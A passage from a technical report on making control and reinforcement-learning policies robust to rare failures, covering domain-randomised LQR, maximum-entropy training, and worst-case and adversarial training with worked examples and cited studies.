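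Fujinami and colleagues couldn't get a better proof because they couldn't rule out that, over a wide range, the randomised gain has a very high cost near the true system while performing well elsewhere. This remains possible even with an infinite penalty for instability, because a barely stable system has a finite cost.

In one of their examples, the true system is x′ = 1.05x + u + noise, with cost x² + 1000u², and the engineer estimates the coefficient 1.05 as 1.01. Certainty equivalence then gives a gain of −0.0424, so the true closed loop has ρ = 1.0076 and is unstable. Robust control over any range of coefficients that lies within 0.3 to 1.8 and includes 1.05 gives a stabilising gain.

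A short test would miss this instability. Over 50 steps from rest, the unstable gain has a mean cost of about 93 per step, slightly lower than the true system's optimal gain at about 94, because it uses so little control effort. After 100 steps, the figures are about 249 and 103. Domain randomisation over an interval around 1.05 would rule out the unstable gain with an infinite horizon, but might not with a 50-step horizon.

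The general theory is very conservative in this example. The basic theorem for domain randomisation requires a range no wider than ‖P‖⁻⁵/256, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ here, but a direct calculation shows that one gain can stabilise every system within 0.75 of the true coefficient.

### Training when some systems are unstable

When the current gain fails to stabilise a sampled system, that system's cost is infinite and has no usable gradient. The 2025 algorithm of Fujinami and colleagues starts from the certainty-equivalent gain and draws a fixed sample of systems. At each step, it adds up the gradients only from the systems that the current gain stabilises.

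This leaves out the systems that make the mean cost infinite. It worked in the experiments when the steps were small enough. A plausible reason is that systems just inside the edge of stability have very large gradients, which push the gain away from the edge and can bring similar unstable systems back inside. A small group of systems unlike the rest may not benefit from this effect, so training could settle on a gain that never stabilises them while the cost over the remaining systems looks normal. Fujinami and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges.

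The omission would be easy to monitor, though, because the program already computes ρ for each sampled system to decide which gradients to use. Reporting the fraction of systems it leaves out would give a rough Monte Carlo estimate of the probability of instability.

*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a temporary discount to avoid leaving systems out. Discounting costs by γ per step has the same effect as multiplying A and B by √γ, so the cost stays finite as long as ρ is below 1/√γ. This permits growth of about 0.5% per step at γ = 0.99 and about 2.6% at γ = 0.95. A discount that stays in the objective can therefore hide the instability of the loop with ρ = 1.02.

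Their algorithm gradually removes the discount. It starts with γ small enough that a gain of zero has a low cost, then improves the gain by gradient descent. It then raises γ until the cost is between 2.5 and 4 times as high, and repeats both steps until γ = 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the final gain stabilises every sampled system, and its mean cost over the sample is as close to the minimum as desired.

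Fujinami and colleagues' main assumption is that the systems are nearly identical. For a scalar system with a coefficient of 1.05 and B, Q and R all equal to 1, their condition allows the coefficient to vary by about one ten-millionth. The method tolerated much more variation in simulation, where it succeeded on a pendulum whose mass and length each varied between 0.75 and 1.25. They found no case in which differences between systems prevented convergence, except where no single gain could stabilise them all. They also replaced the mean with a risk measure, and this version converged in simulation but has no convergence guarantee.

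Under the same assumption, Fujinami and colleagues also bound the mean cost over the full distribution. With high probability, this cost exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the chosen optimisation tolerance plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled systems. The guarantee doesn't extend to wider ranges, where a sample can miss the systems on which a gain fails. An infinite horizon doesn't reveal failures on systems that are never sampled. If a gain fails on 1% of the systems in the distribution, a random sample of 8 has a 92% chance of missing all of them. The chance is 61% for a sample of 50 and 0.7% for a sample of 500.

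In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) draw new systems at every gradient step. They tested this on a linear model of a pole on a cart, with pole lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. They ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 steps, with 8 systems per step, and compared the results with training on 8 fixed systems. Fresh sampling produced controller gains with lower mean cost and less variation between trials, but took an average of 40.5 seconds per run instead of 33.1.

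Fresh sampling draws 80,000 systems in such a run, so a type that makes up 1% of the distribution appears about 800 times. The convergence proof assumes that the starting gain already stabilises every system in the range, and shows that later steps preserve this with high probability, so it doesn't cover recovery from an unstable system. It also requires the range to be narrow, a condition Nguyen-Le and Matni call very restrictive.

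In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) assume that one gain can stabilise every system and that training starts from a gain that stabilises the sample. Their algorithm computes each system's long-run cost and state variance under the current gain. It then holds those quantities fixed to solve for a better gain and moves only part of the way towards it. They prove that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the mean cost. The gains then approach a point where the gradient is zero. To show that this point is the global optimum and that convergence is fast, they must also assume *gradient dominance*, which bounds the remaining excess cost by the squared gradient. Their simulations used 50 sampled pendulums with masses and lengths within 25% of nominal, so the stability guarantee covers only those 50, not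 the whole range.

### When no single gain can work

Sometimes no controller of the chosen kind can stabilise every system in the training range. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example x′ = ax + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A gain k stabilises the first system only if it lies between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if it lies between 0.1 and 2.1. Every fixed gain therefore has an infinite mean cost, which reveals the conflict but gives no basis for ranking the gains or finding a solution.

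A finite horizon or a bounded reward would make it possible to rank policies, but the ranking might be bad. If 99% of systems had a = 1.1 and the penalty for failure were bounded, training could raise the average reward by stabilising those systems and leaving the other 1% unstable.

A controller that remembers the previous state can stabilize both systems in this example. Setting u to −0.21 times the previous state gives ρ ≈ 0.85 in each. Without control, two steps multiply the state by a², which is 1.21 for either sign of a, so the controller can determine which way to push from the previous state but not from the current state alone.

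Fujinami and colleagues turned this into a training method. When the temporary discount can't rise any further, the algorithm lets the controller use one more past state and starts again. For a fixed gain in the example above, the discount would stop rising at about γ = 0.83, so a stalled discount is a useful warning. In a harder test, they sampled ten pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5.0. The cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used five states, the current one and the four before it.

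Memory doesn't always let one controller stabilise every system. In x′ = x + bu, where b is 1.1 or −1.1, the same action pushes the two systems in opposite directions, and no linear controller can stabilise both, even with memory. A nonlinear controller could in principle tell them apart by trying a small push and observing the result. The convergence theorem for controllers with memory again assumes that the systems are closely similar and that the starting controller stabilises all of them. The permitted difference between systems shrinks as memory grows, although the examples show that more memory can make it possible to stabilise more varied systems.

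### A test on a real cart-pole

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) tested simulation-trained policies on a laboratory cart-pole without further training. One policy swung the pole up and another balanced it. The balancing policy transferred without domain randomisation and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees.

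The first swing-up policy succeeded in a noiseless simulation but broke the cart's plastic wheel in less than two seconds. At one point its command went from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. Xu and Tran then added a filter that smooths the voltage and trained several new policies. In some runs they widened the randomisation range gradually, a form of *curriculum learning*.

They simulated 100 episodes for each policy under increasing disturbance. Most of the disturbance was noise in the state and action, since, according to the paper, the parameters varied by at most 0.1% in these tests. The table gives the mean reward in the cleanest condition and the number of successful swing-ups in the cleanest and most severe conditions.

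| Parameters varied in training | Curriculum | Mean reward, clean | Swing-ups, clean | Swing-ups, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three motor parameters, ±5% | yes | −1,371 | 100 | 100 |
| Those three and hinge damping, ±10% | yes | −1,329 | 100 | 88 |
| Those three and hinge damping, ±10% | no | −915 | 0 | 0 |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | yes | −1,331 | 100 | 88 |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | no | −1,454 | 100 | 0 |
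| None (first run) | no | −1,334 | 100 | 83 |
| None (second run) | no | −1,341 | 100 | 82 |

Only the policy trained with three parameters varied by 5% worked in the laboratory. Its mean reward in clean simulation ranked sixth of seven. The policy with the highest mean reward never swung the pole up, so Xu and Tran conclude that expected reward alone isn't enough to choose a controller.

It is less clear that the narrow range caused the success, because Xu and Tran could not train the three-parameter version without a curriculum, and they describe their laboratory evidence as limited. The successful system also typically took 15 to 40 seconds to raise the pole and balance it. Still, the wider ranges did no better in simulation and failed on the machine, so widening the range isn't a reliable way to make a policy safer. Fujinami and colleagues had a more favourable result in 2025, when their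 randomised controller kept a real rotary pendulum upright and near the centre more often than a controller designed from the rough parameter estimates alone.

### Outside the chosen range

Average cost across randomised simulators gives no information about systems that the training program cannot draw. In the scalar system x′ = ax + u, a gain of −0.2 stabilises every a between 0.9 and 1.1, and its mean cost over that range is finite even over an infinite horizon. The loop becomes unstable at a = 1.2. If the real machine has a = 1.3, the state grows by 10% per step, but the average cost in training does not change.

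Widening the sampling range can compensate for a wrong parameter value, but only if the simulator has that parameter. Xu and Tran's equations of motion include motor constants, masses and friction but no term for wheel slip, so no choice of ranges would have produced a slipping wheel in simulation. If the program keeps each draw fixed throughout an episode, later changes can also fall outside the distribution, such as a robot picking up a load halfway through a task.

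The theorems about randomised LQR mostly do not cover misspecified models. In their data-efficiency results, Fujinami and colleagues assume that the real system is linear and, with high probability, lies inside the sampled region. They list misspecification as an open problem, although robustness to such errors is a common explanation for the success of domain randomisation in robotics.

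## Does maximum-entropy training protect against rare failure?

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for disturbances by varying the simulator, whereas maximum-entropy training varies the policy's own actions. The policy draws each action from a probability distribution, and the objective rewards both a high return and a wide distribution. A policy that succeeds despite its own random actions should also tolerate some outside disturbance. Experiments support this for moderate disturbances, but the objective doesn't measure rare failures, and in some tasks it steers training away from the only actions that keep the system under control.

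### The objective and its temperature

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give the objective that SAC maximises:

J = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the action distribution, the average of −log π(a|s). For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, H is ln σ + 1.42 per motor, so doubling σ always adds 0.69. The *temperature* α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. At α = 0.2, doubling the noise in all eight motors of a robot adds 1.1 per step to the objective. As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the ordinary expected return.

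Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature α by ten, so a value of α that works for one task can fail on another. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the user choose a minimum average entropy, and the program adjusts α to meet it. The policy can still act almost deterministically in some states if it acts more randomly in others.

Intuitively, maximum-entropy training makes a policy more robust by teaching it to avoid places where a random step could cause failure. For example, a policy that takes random steps beside a ledge falls off in some training episodes, which lowers its return, so training moves it away from the edge. The entropy bonus keeps training from removing the randomness instead.

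Haarnoja and colleagues credit this effect for the behaviour of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours. Without further training, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. The paper reports no failure rates for these tests and no comparison with a policy trained without the bonus, so although the controller was robust in these tests, we can't tell whether the bonus was the reason.

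### What the robustness theorem covers

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, relate the entropy objective to a worst-case objective, in which an adversary sees the policy and then changes the task within a budget ε. They start with changes to the reward. The adversary can replace r with any r̃ that satisfies

E[ Σₜ log ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a)) da ] ≤ ε

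The average is over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make a large change in a few states or a small change in many.

One of their examples is a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the best policy under the entropy objective picks the better action 73% of the time and scores 2.31. With ε = 0, the adversary's worst choice against this policy is to set both rewards to 2.31. Against a policy that always picks the better action, it can hold that action's reward at 2 and raise the other without limit. The random policy therefore has the higher worst case, but only because the adversary's changes are all increases. A budget of 0.69 is just enough to include the original rewards in the set, and the two worst cases then fall to 1.62 and 1.31. (The theorem states exact equality with the entropy objective for some positive ε, but in this example equality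 requires ε = 0.)

The result for dynamics applies to episodes of T steps with positive rewards. Training has to use a different, "pessimistic" reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action)

The second term favours states where the dynamics are already noisy, and it drops out if the noise is the same everywhere. The adversary replaces the training dynamics p with p̃, at a cost of

d(p, p̃) = Σₜ log ∬ p(s′|sₜ, a) / p̃(s′|sₜ, a) da ds′

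The set contains all dynamics whose average cost, over the policy's trajectories in training, is at most ε. The bound on the worst expected return in this set is

log(worst expected return) ≥ J(r̄) + log T − ε

where J(r̄) is the entropy objective with the pessimistic reward and α = 1. The paper's version omits the −ε, apparently because the proof turns the budget into a penalty and loses a constant. A one-step task shows that the term is needed. Suppose that two actions are equally likely, two next states are equally likely, and the reward is always 1. No change to the dynamics can move the expected return from 1 (or 1.69 with the entropy bonus), yet the bound without ε is 4. Leaving the dynamics unchanged already costs log 4, and subtracting this gives the correct value of 1.

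Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the set of reward changes grows with the policy's entropy, because they calculate that ε is at least T times the average entropy for discrete actions. With the missing term restored, a more accurate conclusion is that entropy raises the guaranteed return for a given budget, while a larger budget lowers it. Their appendix also shows that raising the temperature shrinks the set for a fixed reward function.

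### What the bound leaves out

Some ordinary disturbances lie outside the set. The penalty is infinite if the adversary blocks a transition that was possible in training, so the set excludes a new wall across a path that the robot used to take. In an example with bell-shaped noise, the adversary can push the next state sideways only if it also makes the dynamics noisier, because, as Eysenbach and Levine note, the penalty would be infinite if the variance stayed the same.

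The theorem also assumes that the dynamics have finite entropy. Deterministic dynamics over continuous states have an entropy of minus infinity, so this assumption excludes many standard benchmarks. For example, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that the simulated robots they used are deterministic once the random seed is fixed.

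Even inside the set, the guarantee can be very weak. The bound is on the logarithm of the return, so each unit of ε divides the guaranteed return by about 2.7. If the adversary's cost exceeds the combined entropy of the policy and dynamics by 0.1 per step, the guaranteed return after 1,000 steps shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The pessimistic reward also divides log r by T, which is equivalent to training on log r with a temperature of T. The temperature for a 1,000-step task is therefore 1,000, and the best policy could be close to random.

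For rare failures, the bound's most important limitation is that it takes the worst case over dynamics but still averages return over episodes under each one. It could therefore hold by a wide margin for a policy that, like policy A earlier, falls once in a thousand episodes under all of those dynamics.

### Experiments with disturbed robots

The 2021 experiments tested robustness more directly, although at much lower temperatures than the theorem implies for long tasks. In one, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then put three blocks, each 3 cm wide, in the way. They ran 100 episodes with each of two SAC policies, one trained at a temperature of 0.01 and the other at 0.00001. The policy trained at the higher temperature used many routes and often got round the blocks, while the other almost always hit them.

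They also moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the policies did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the highest temperature still did well when the displacement was large. In a peg-insertion task, they used a program to search for the worst position of the hole. Policies from both kinds of training succeeded nearly 100% of the time for small displacements, but only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm. Neither succeeded at larger displacements.

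Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with a high temperature to two methods designed for robustness, which train against an adversary, on simulated robots whose masses had been changed. They repeated the training with five seeds and ran each final policy for 30 episodes. SAC's average return was at least competitive with that of the other two methods. In a separate test with five actions and five possible reward functions, a method based on the entropy objective reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random.

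The test of adversarial rewards on four simulated robots is weaker evidence, because SAC did well on a score very close to the one it was trained to maximise. The worst reward in the set is r − log π(a|s), and its expected sum is the maximum-entropy objective.

These experiments show that maximum-entropy training can help a policy handle disturbances that were absent from training. They provide little evidence about rare failures, since the main results are average returns and success rates over at most 100 episodes. Choosing among many routes at random makes consistent failure less likely, but it can cause occasional failures where a fixed route would have none. For example, if one of five equally good routes has a hidden hazard, a policy that chooses at random fails in 20% of episodes, while a policy with a fixed route fails either always or never.

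### When entropy leads to certain failure

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes tasks in which the entropy bonus does harm. It begins with a toy problem that has two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

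The best plan is obviously to enter the good state and choose an action near zero. Under the entropy objective, however, the value of a state also includes the entropy that the policy can collect there. This *soft value* is

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a) / α) da

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. At α = 1, the calculation is:

- In the good state, the policy has to stay within a band of width 0.2. It earns a reward of 1 and an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61, for a total of −0.61.
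- In the bad state, it can spread its actions over the full width of 2. It earns −1 and an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69, for a total of −0.31.

After discounting at γ = 0.99, the bad state is worth −0.304 and the alternative −0.603, so the bad state scores higher. The exact optimal policy under this objective enters it 57% of the time. SAC did worse in practice because it uses a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak. Training placed that peak in the middle of the wrong half, so almost every episode ended in failure. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice.

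The good state has the higher soft value whenever the temperature α is below about 0.87, so the commonly used value of 0.2 would avoid the failure here. But a low temperature isn't a general remedy, because Zhang and colleagues show that rescaling the rewards recreates the problem at any positive temperature.

They also prove that any task with continuous actions can be turned into an unfavourable task of this kind. The construction inserts an extra state between a chosen state and each state that can follow it. In the extra state, one range of actions continues the original task and another ends the episode. By adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the final reward, the designer can give the extra state any soft value, and so make the maximum-entropy policy choose any distribution of actions in the state before it. A small compensating reward for continuing leaves the ordinary best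 policy unchanged. If the designer does this at every state, the maximum-entropy policy can get the return of the worst policy in the original task, even though the best achievable return is unchanged.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee of good performance, but it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in three tasks: driving a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a straight path, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did worse than PPO on all three, with five seeds per algorithm. The comparison is clearest for the quadrotor. SAC learned to fly it in a simplified version where the policy controlled only total thrust and pitch, but always failed when the policy had to set the four rotor speeds separately.

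To test whether entropy was responsible, they trained a second value estimate on the same data without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, this estimate was highest in a small region of actions that braked and steered back, which is what PPO did. The soft estimate, which included the entropy term, favoured continuing away from the track because the policy could act more randomly in the states that followed.

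They then changed SAC to use the ordinary estimate wherever the two disagreed strongly. This adaptive version still rewards randomness in the current action, but in those states it leaves out the reward for future entropy. They made the same change to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations, presumably across training runs.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
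|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC, adaptive | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, adaptive | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The adaptive version improved the mean on both difficult tasks for both algorithms, which supports the explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the SAC results for the vehicle overlap widely. On Hopper, the adaptive version tripled SAC's standard deviation and slightly lowered its mean. Zhang and colleagues don't propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates across all actions is unrealistic when there are many motors.

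The entropy bonus helped on other tasks. SAC clearly outperformed PPO on Hopper, an acrobot, and a task that required going around a wall. PPO stopped in front of the wall because every small change to its policy looked worse, while the soft value led SAC towards the ends of the wall.

### Why both results can be true

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem guarantees a policy a minimum return when something disturbs the task. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, only a narrow band of actions keeps control. A policy confined to that band has low entropy, so the theorem guarantees it only a low return. This low guarantee is reasonable if disturbances are likely to push the policy's actions outside the band.

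In the toy problem, suppose that a disturbance spoils the second action with probability q. Entering the good state then earns 1 − 21q on average, compared with −1 in the bad state, so the bad state is better only if q is above 9.5%. If q is one in a thousand, the good state earns 0.979 on average, but the maximum-entropy policy still chooses the bad state and takes a certain loss to avoid a rare failure. The objective does not depend on q, so it penalises the narrow band by the same amount whether disturbances are common or never happen.

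### Whether entropy reveals rare failures

The entropy objective does not measure how often a policy fails. Take policies A and B from the start of the report, where A sometimes falls but has a mean return 14 higher than B's. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot has one motor and α is 0.2. The objective ranks B above A if B's action noise is more than about 7% wider than A's, and ranks A first if the two are equally noisy. The objective can therefore rank the policies correctly, but because of their action noise rather than A's falls.

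Evidence from trained policies doesn't suggest that the protection is reliable either. SAC policies were among the chaotic and update-sensitive ones described earlier. They outperformed TD3 policies under sensor noise but not under action noise, even though action noise is the disturbance that most resembles their training.

The entropy in each state can still help engineers choose where to test. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine's policy acted almost deterministically beside obstacles that carried a penalty and more randomly in open space. A sudden drop in entropy can therefore mark a state where few actions work, and an engineer could start extra tests from it. Disagreement between Zhang and colleagues' two value estimates could be used in a similar way. Neither signal gives a failure probability, and both depend on value estimates that may be wrong in states rarely visited in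 training.

### Deploying the mean action

When engineers switch off the randomness for deployment, the policy takes the mean of its action distribution. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC this way on their simulated benchmarks. The robustness theorem requires every action to have a positive probability, so it doesn't cover the resulting deterministic policy. With continuous actions, such a policy has an entropy of minus infinity, and the guaranteed return therefore falls to zero.

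Some of the practical benefit may remain when the policy's randomness is turned off. A policy that learned to keep away from a ledge will probably still do so, and its own noise can no longer push it over the edge. But the benefit of using many routes disappears, because the mean action gives the same route every time from the same start. In the toy problem, the exact maximum-entropy policy enters the good state 43% of the time, while SAC's mean action always leads to the bad one.

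Switching off the randomness also removes the smoothing of the return described earlier. To study this smoothing, Ahmed and colleagues in 2019 trained simple policies with different amounts of action noise and evaluated them without noise. On Hopper and Walker, the final policies trained with more noise had mean rewards 2 to 8 times as high as those trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was also ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, which suggests a smoother return.

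Around one poor Hopper policy, the return curved downwards along about 84% of random parameter directions when the noise was off, as it would near a local peak. With σ = 1, it curved downwards along almost none of them, and a path of steadily rising return led from this policy to a much better one. HalfCheetah showed little of this effect, so the smoothing depends on the task.

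## What does a worst-case objective reveal, and what does it miss?

Training on a worst-case objective looks for the policy whose lowest expected return over a stated set of conditions is as high as possible:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J(π, P)

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when the environment behaves according to P, and 𝒫 is the *uncertainty set*. The worst-case score does not depend on how probable each member of 𝒫 is. A policy that loses control under one member therefore scores low even if that member almost never occurs, whereas domain randomisation averages over members, so such a rare failure would have little effect on the score.

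J is still an average, as in the robustness theorem for entropy. If policy A from the start of the report falls because of a rare random gust, and the set contains only different robot masses, A can score 999 at every mass. If the minimisation is also over gusts, A scores 0. The designer therefore determines which rare failures count by choosing which sources of variation go into the set.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark, cover three common kinds of set:

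- **Dynamics.** A *robust Markov decision process* has a set of alternative rules for how the next state follows from the current state and action.
- **Forces.** In adversarial training, a second program pushes the robot with a force of limited size.
- **Observation errors.** The true state stays the same, but an adversary shifts the policy's sensor readings by up to a fixed amount.

The result also depends on how often the adversary can choose a disturbance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) places the minimum inside a recursion over time steps, so the disturbance can change at every step in response to the state. A floor that can switch between slippery and sticky at each footstep is at least as hard to walk on as the worst floor with constant friction.

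### Best on average, with almost no margin

The classical case for worst-case design comes from control theory. The LQR controller described earlier requires the full state. When the sensors are noisy and incomplete, engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the readings, and apply the LQR gain to the estimate. The combination is called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control. If the model is correct, no other controller has a lower mean cost.

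LQR with the full state is guaranteed to stay stable even if the motor delivers only half the commanded effort. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG has no such guaranteed margin.

Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one control u and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are random noise with intensities σ and 1, and the running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the real motor deliver m times the commanded effort, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The loop is unstable whenever

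m > 1 + 1/(fd)

With q = σ = 1, a motor 5.6% too strong is enough to make the machine unstable. The threshold falls to 0.67% with q = σ = 100, and to about 0.01% with both at 10,000. If the controller could measure both states, the same machine with q = 1 would stay stable for every motor gain m above 0.47.

The mean cost does not reveal the instability because it averages over the noise and keeps m fixed at 1. The instability can also develop slowly enough to go unnoticed in a short test. With q = σ = 1 and a motor 10% too strong, the error grows by roughly 10% per unit of time. Engineers had often tried to make a controller less sensitive by reducing the weight on control effort or assuming more noise in the machine. Doyle pointed out that both changes shrink the margin here, and concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

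### Bounding the worst amplification

*H-infinity control* replaces the mean cost with a bound on amplification. If w is a sequence of disturbances and z is the sequence of errors it causes, the designer requires the size of z (the square root of the sum of squares) to be at most b times the size of w, for every possible w. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) puts LQR and H-infinity control in one framework. LQR has only random disturbances, H-infinity control has only worst-case disturbances of limited average power, and a third, mixed problem has both.

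The earlier loop with one state variable, x′ = ρx + w, shows how the measures differ. Under random noise of variance 1, the mean squared state settles at 1/(1 − ρ²). The worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction, whose squared size the loop amplifies by 1/(1 − ρ)². When ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the mean squared state goes from 5.3 to 50, and the worst-case amplification goes from 100 to 10,000. Both become infinite as ρ approaches 1, but the worst-case measure grows much faster.

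The bound also shows how much model error the loop can tolerate. If the real machine multiplies the state by ρ + Δ instead of ρ, the error has the same effect as a disturbance equal to Δx. The loop is guaranteed to stay stable if |Δ| times the amplification, 1/(1 − ρ), is below 1. For ρ = 0.9, this allows any error smaller than 0.1 in magnitude.

### Training against an adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Unexpected friction acts like an extra force against the direction of motion, so a policy that withstands well-chosen forces might also withstand a wrong friction value. Their algorithm, RARL, trains the policy (the *protagonist*) together with a second network (the *adversary*) that pushes the robot at fixed points, such as the hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's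 reward with the sign reversed. After giving both networks random parameters, the program repeats two phases:

1. It holds the adversary fixed, runs episodes in which both act, and updates the protagonist to raise the return.
2. It holds the protagonist fixed, runs more episodes, and updates the adversary to lower the return.

The maximum force determines the size of the uncertainty set. The adversary learned some clever attacks. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further. A push in the opposite direction would have been easier to counter, because the cart could slow down.

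In these 2017 experiments, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies per task and compared them with policies trained by the same optimiser without an adversary. The RARL policies had higher returns when the robot's mass or friction changed and when a newly trained adversary attacked them. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy had higher returns on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2D (5,854 against 5,418), and slightly lower returns on Hopper and Swimmer.

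The paper also plots percentiles across the 50 trained policies, ranked by average reward. These show how reliably training produces a good policy, but they don't describe any one policy's worst episodes, where rare failures would appear.

### When alternation destabilises the loop

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the alternating scheme on linear systems, where they could calculate the exact gradients. One of their examples is

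x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

with a cost of x² + u² − 2.0736w² per step. The protagonist minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary a fee for its effort and takes the place of a force limit. The protagonist uses u = −Kx.

The table compares four gains, using values calculated from the example. The third column is the total cost when starting at x = 1 with no adversary. The last column is the highest cost the adversary can cause per unit of squared disturbance, before subtracting the fee of 2.07.

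| Gain K | State multiplied per step by | Cost without adversary | Worst cost per unit of w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.63 | 36.7 | 3.64 |
| −5.20 (lowest cost without adversary) | 0.36 | 32.2 | 1.54 |
| −5.50 (equilibrium of the game) | 0.23 | 32.9 | 1.17 |
| −6.60 | −0.27 | 48.1 | 1.88 |

The gain of −4.60 stabilises the undisturbed system, and its cost is only 14% higher than that of the best gain. Yet the adversary can add 3.64 units of cost for a penalty of 2.07, so larger disturbances keep increasing its net payoff. When Zhang, Hu and Başar started from this gain and updated only the adversary, the adversary's feedback grew until the loop became unstable.

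The gain of −6.60 passes this test, because 1.88 is less than the adversary's penalty. Alternation still failed when each side optimised fully against the other. The adversary settled on w = 2.56x, which incurs a penalty of 13.6x² per step. Once the program froze that response, the protagonist could lower its own total by letting x grow, since a larger state increased the adversary's penalty. Its updates weakened the control until the loop became unstable near K = −2.92, even with tiny steps.

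Neither example applies directly to Pinto and colleagues' robots, because their adversary has a force limit and is not penalized for the force it uses. In a stable linear loop, a limited force can cause only a limited error. The examples still show that a protagonist can learn to exploit a frozen adversary rather than control the system.

The remedy is to find the adversary's best response before every protagonist update, and to keep each update small. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if the starting gain passes the amplification test, every later gain passes it too and the process converges to the equilibrium. With no disturbance, the equilibrium gain performs about 2% worse than the best average-case gain, but it lowers the worst amplification from 1.54 to 1.17. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise replaces simultaneous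 play with a game in which one side commits first and the other responds.

### The minimum is only as good as the search

For a linear system, an engineer can check a matrix inequality to find out whether a gain passes the amplification test. No such check exists for a typical neural-network policy on a simulated robot, so training relies on whatever adversary it finds. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the equilibrium between policy and adversary can be prohibitively hard to find in deep reinforcement learning. The policy's true worst-case expected return is at least as low as any the search finds, so a low score proves that the policy is weak. A high score may only mean that the search missed a stronger adversary.

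Rare instability is hard to find for an adversary that learns from reward. In the experiments by Rahn and colleagues described earlier, failing runs collected reward at nearly the same rate as good ones until a sudden misstep. Until it caused a fall, an adversary would learn little from such rewards about which push to strengthen. But once it finds a push that topples the robot, it can repeat that push in every episode. A failure that random sampling would produce once in a thousand episodes then appears often enough for the protagonist to learn from it.

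One response is to search for failures more directly instead of training a second agent. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) searches for disturbances that break a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car always keeps a safe distance". The designer can then define a failure without inventing a reward function for the adversary, and the adversary has fewer parameters to optimise. A search that finds no violation, either during training or when testing a finished policy, doesn't prove that none exists.

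### Conditions outside the set

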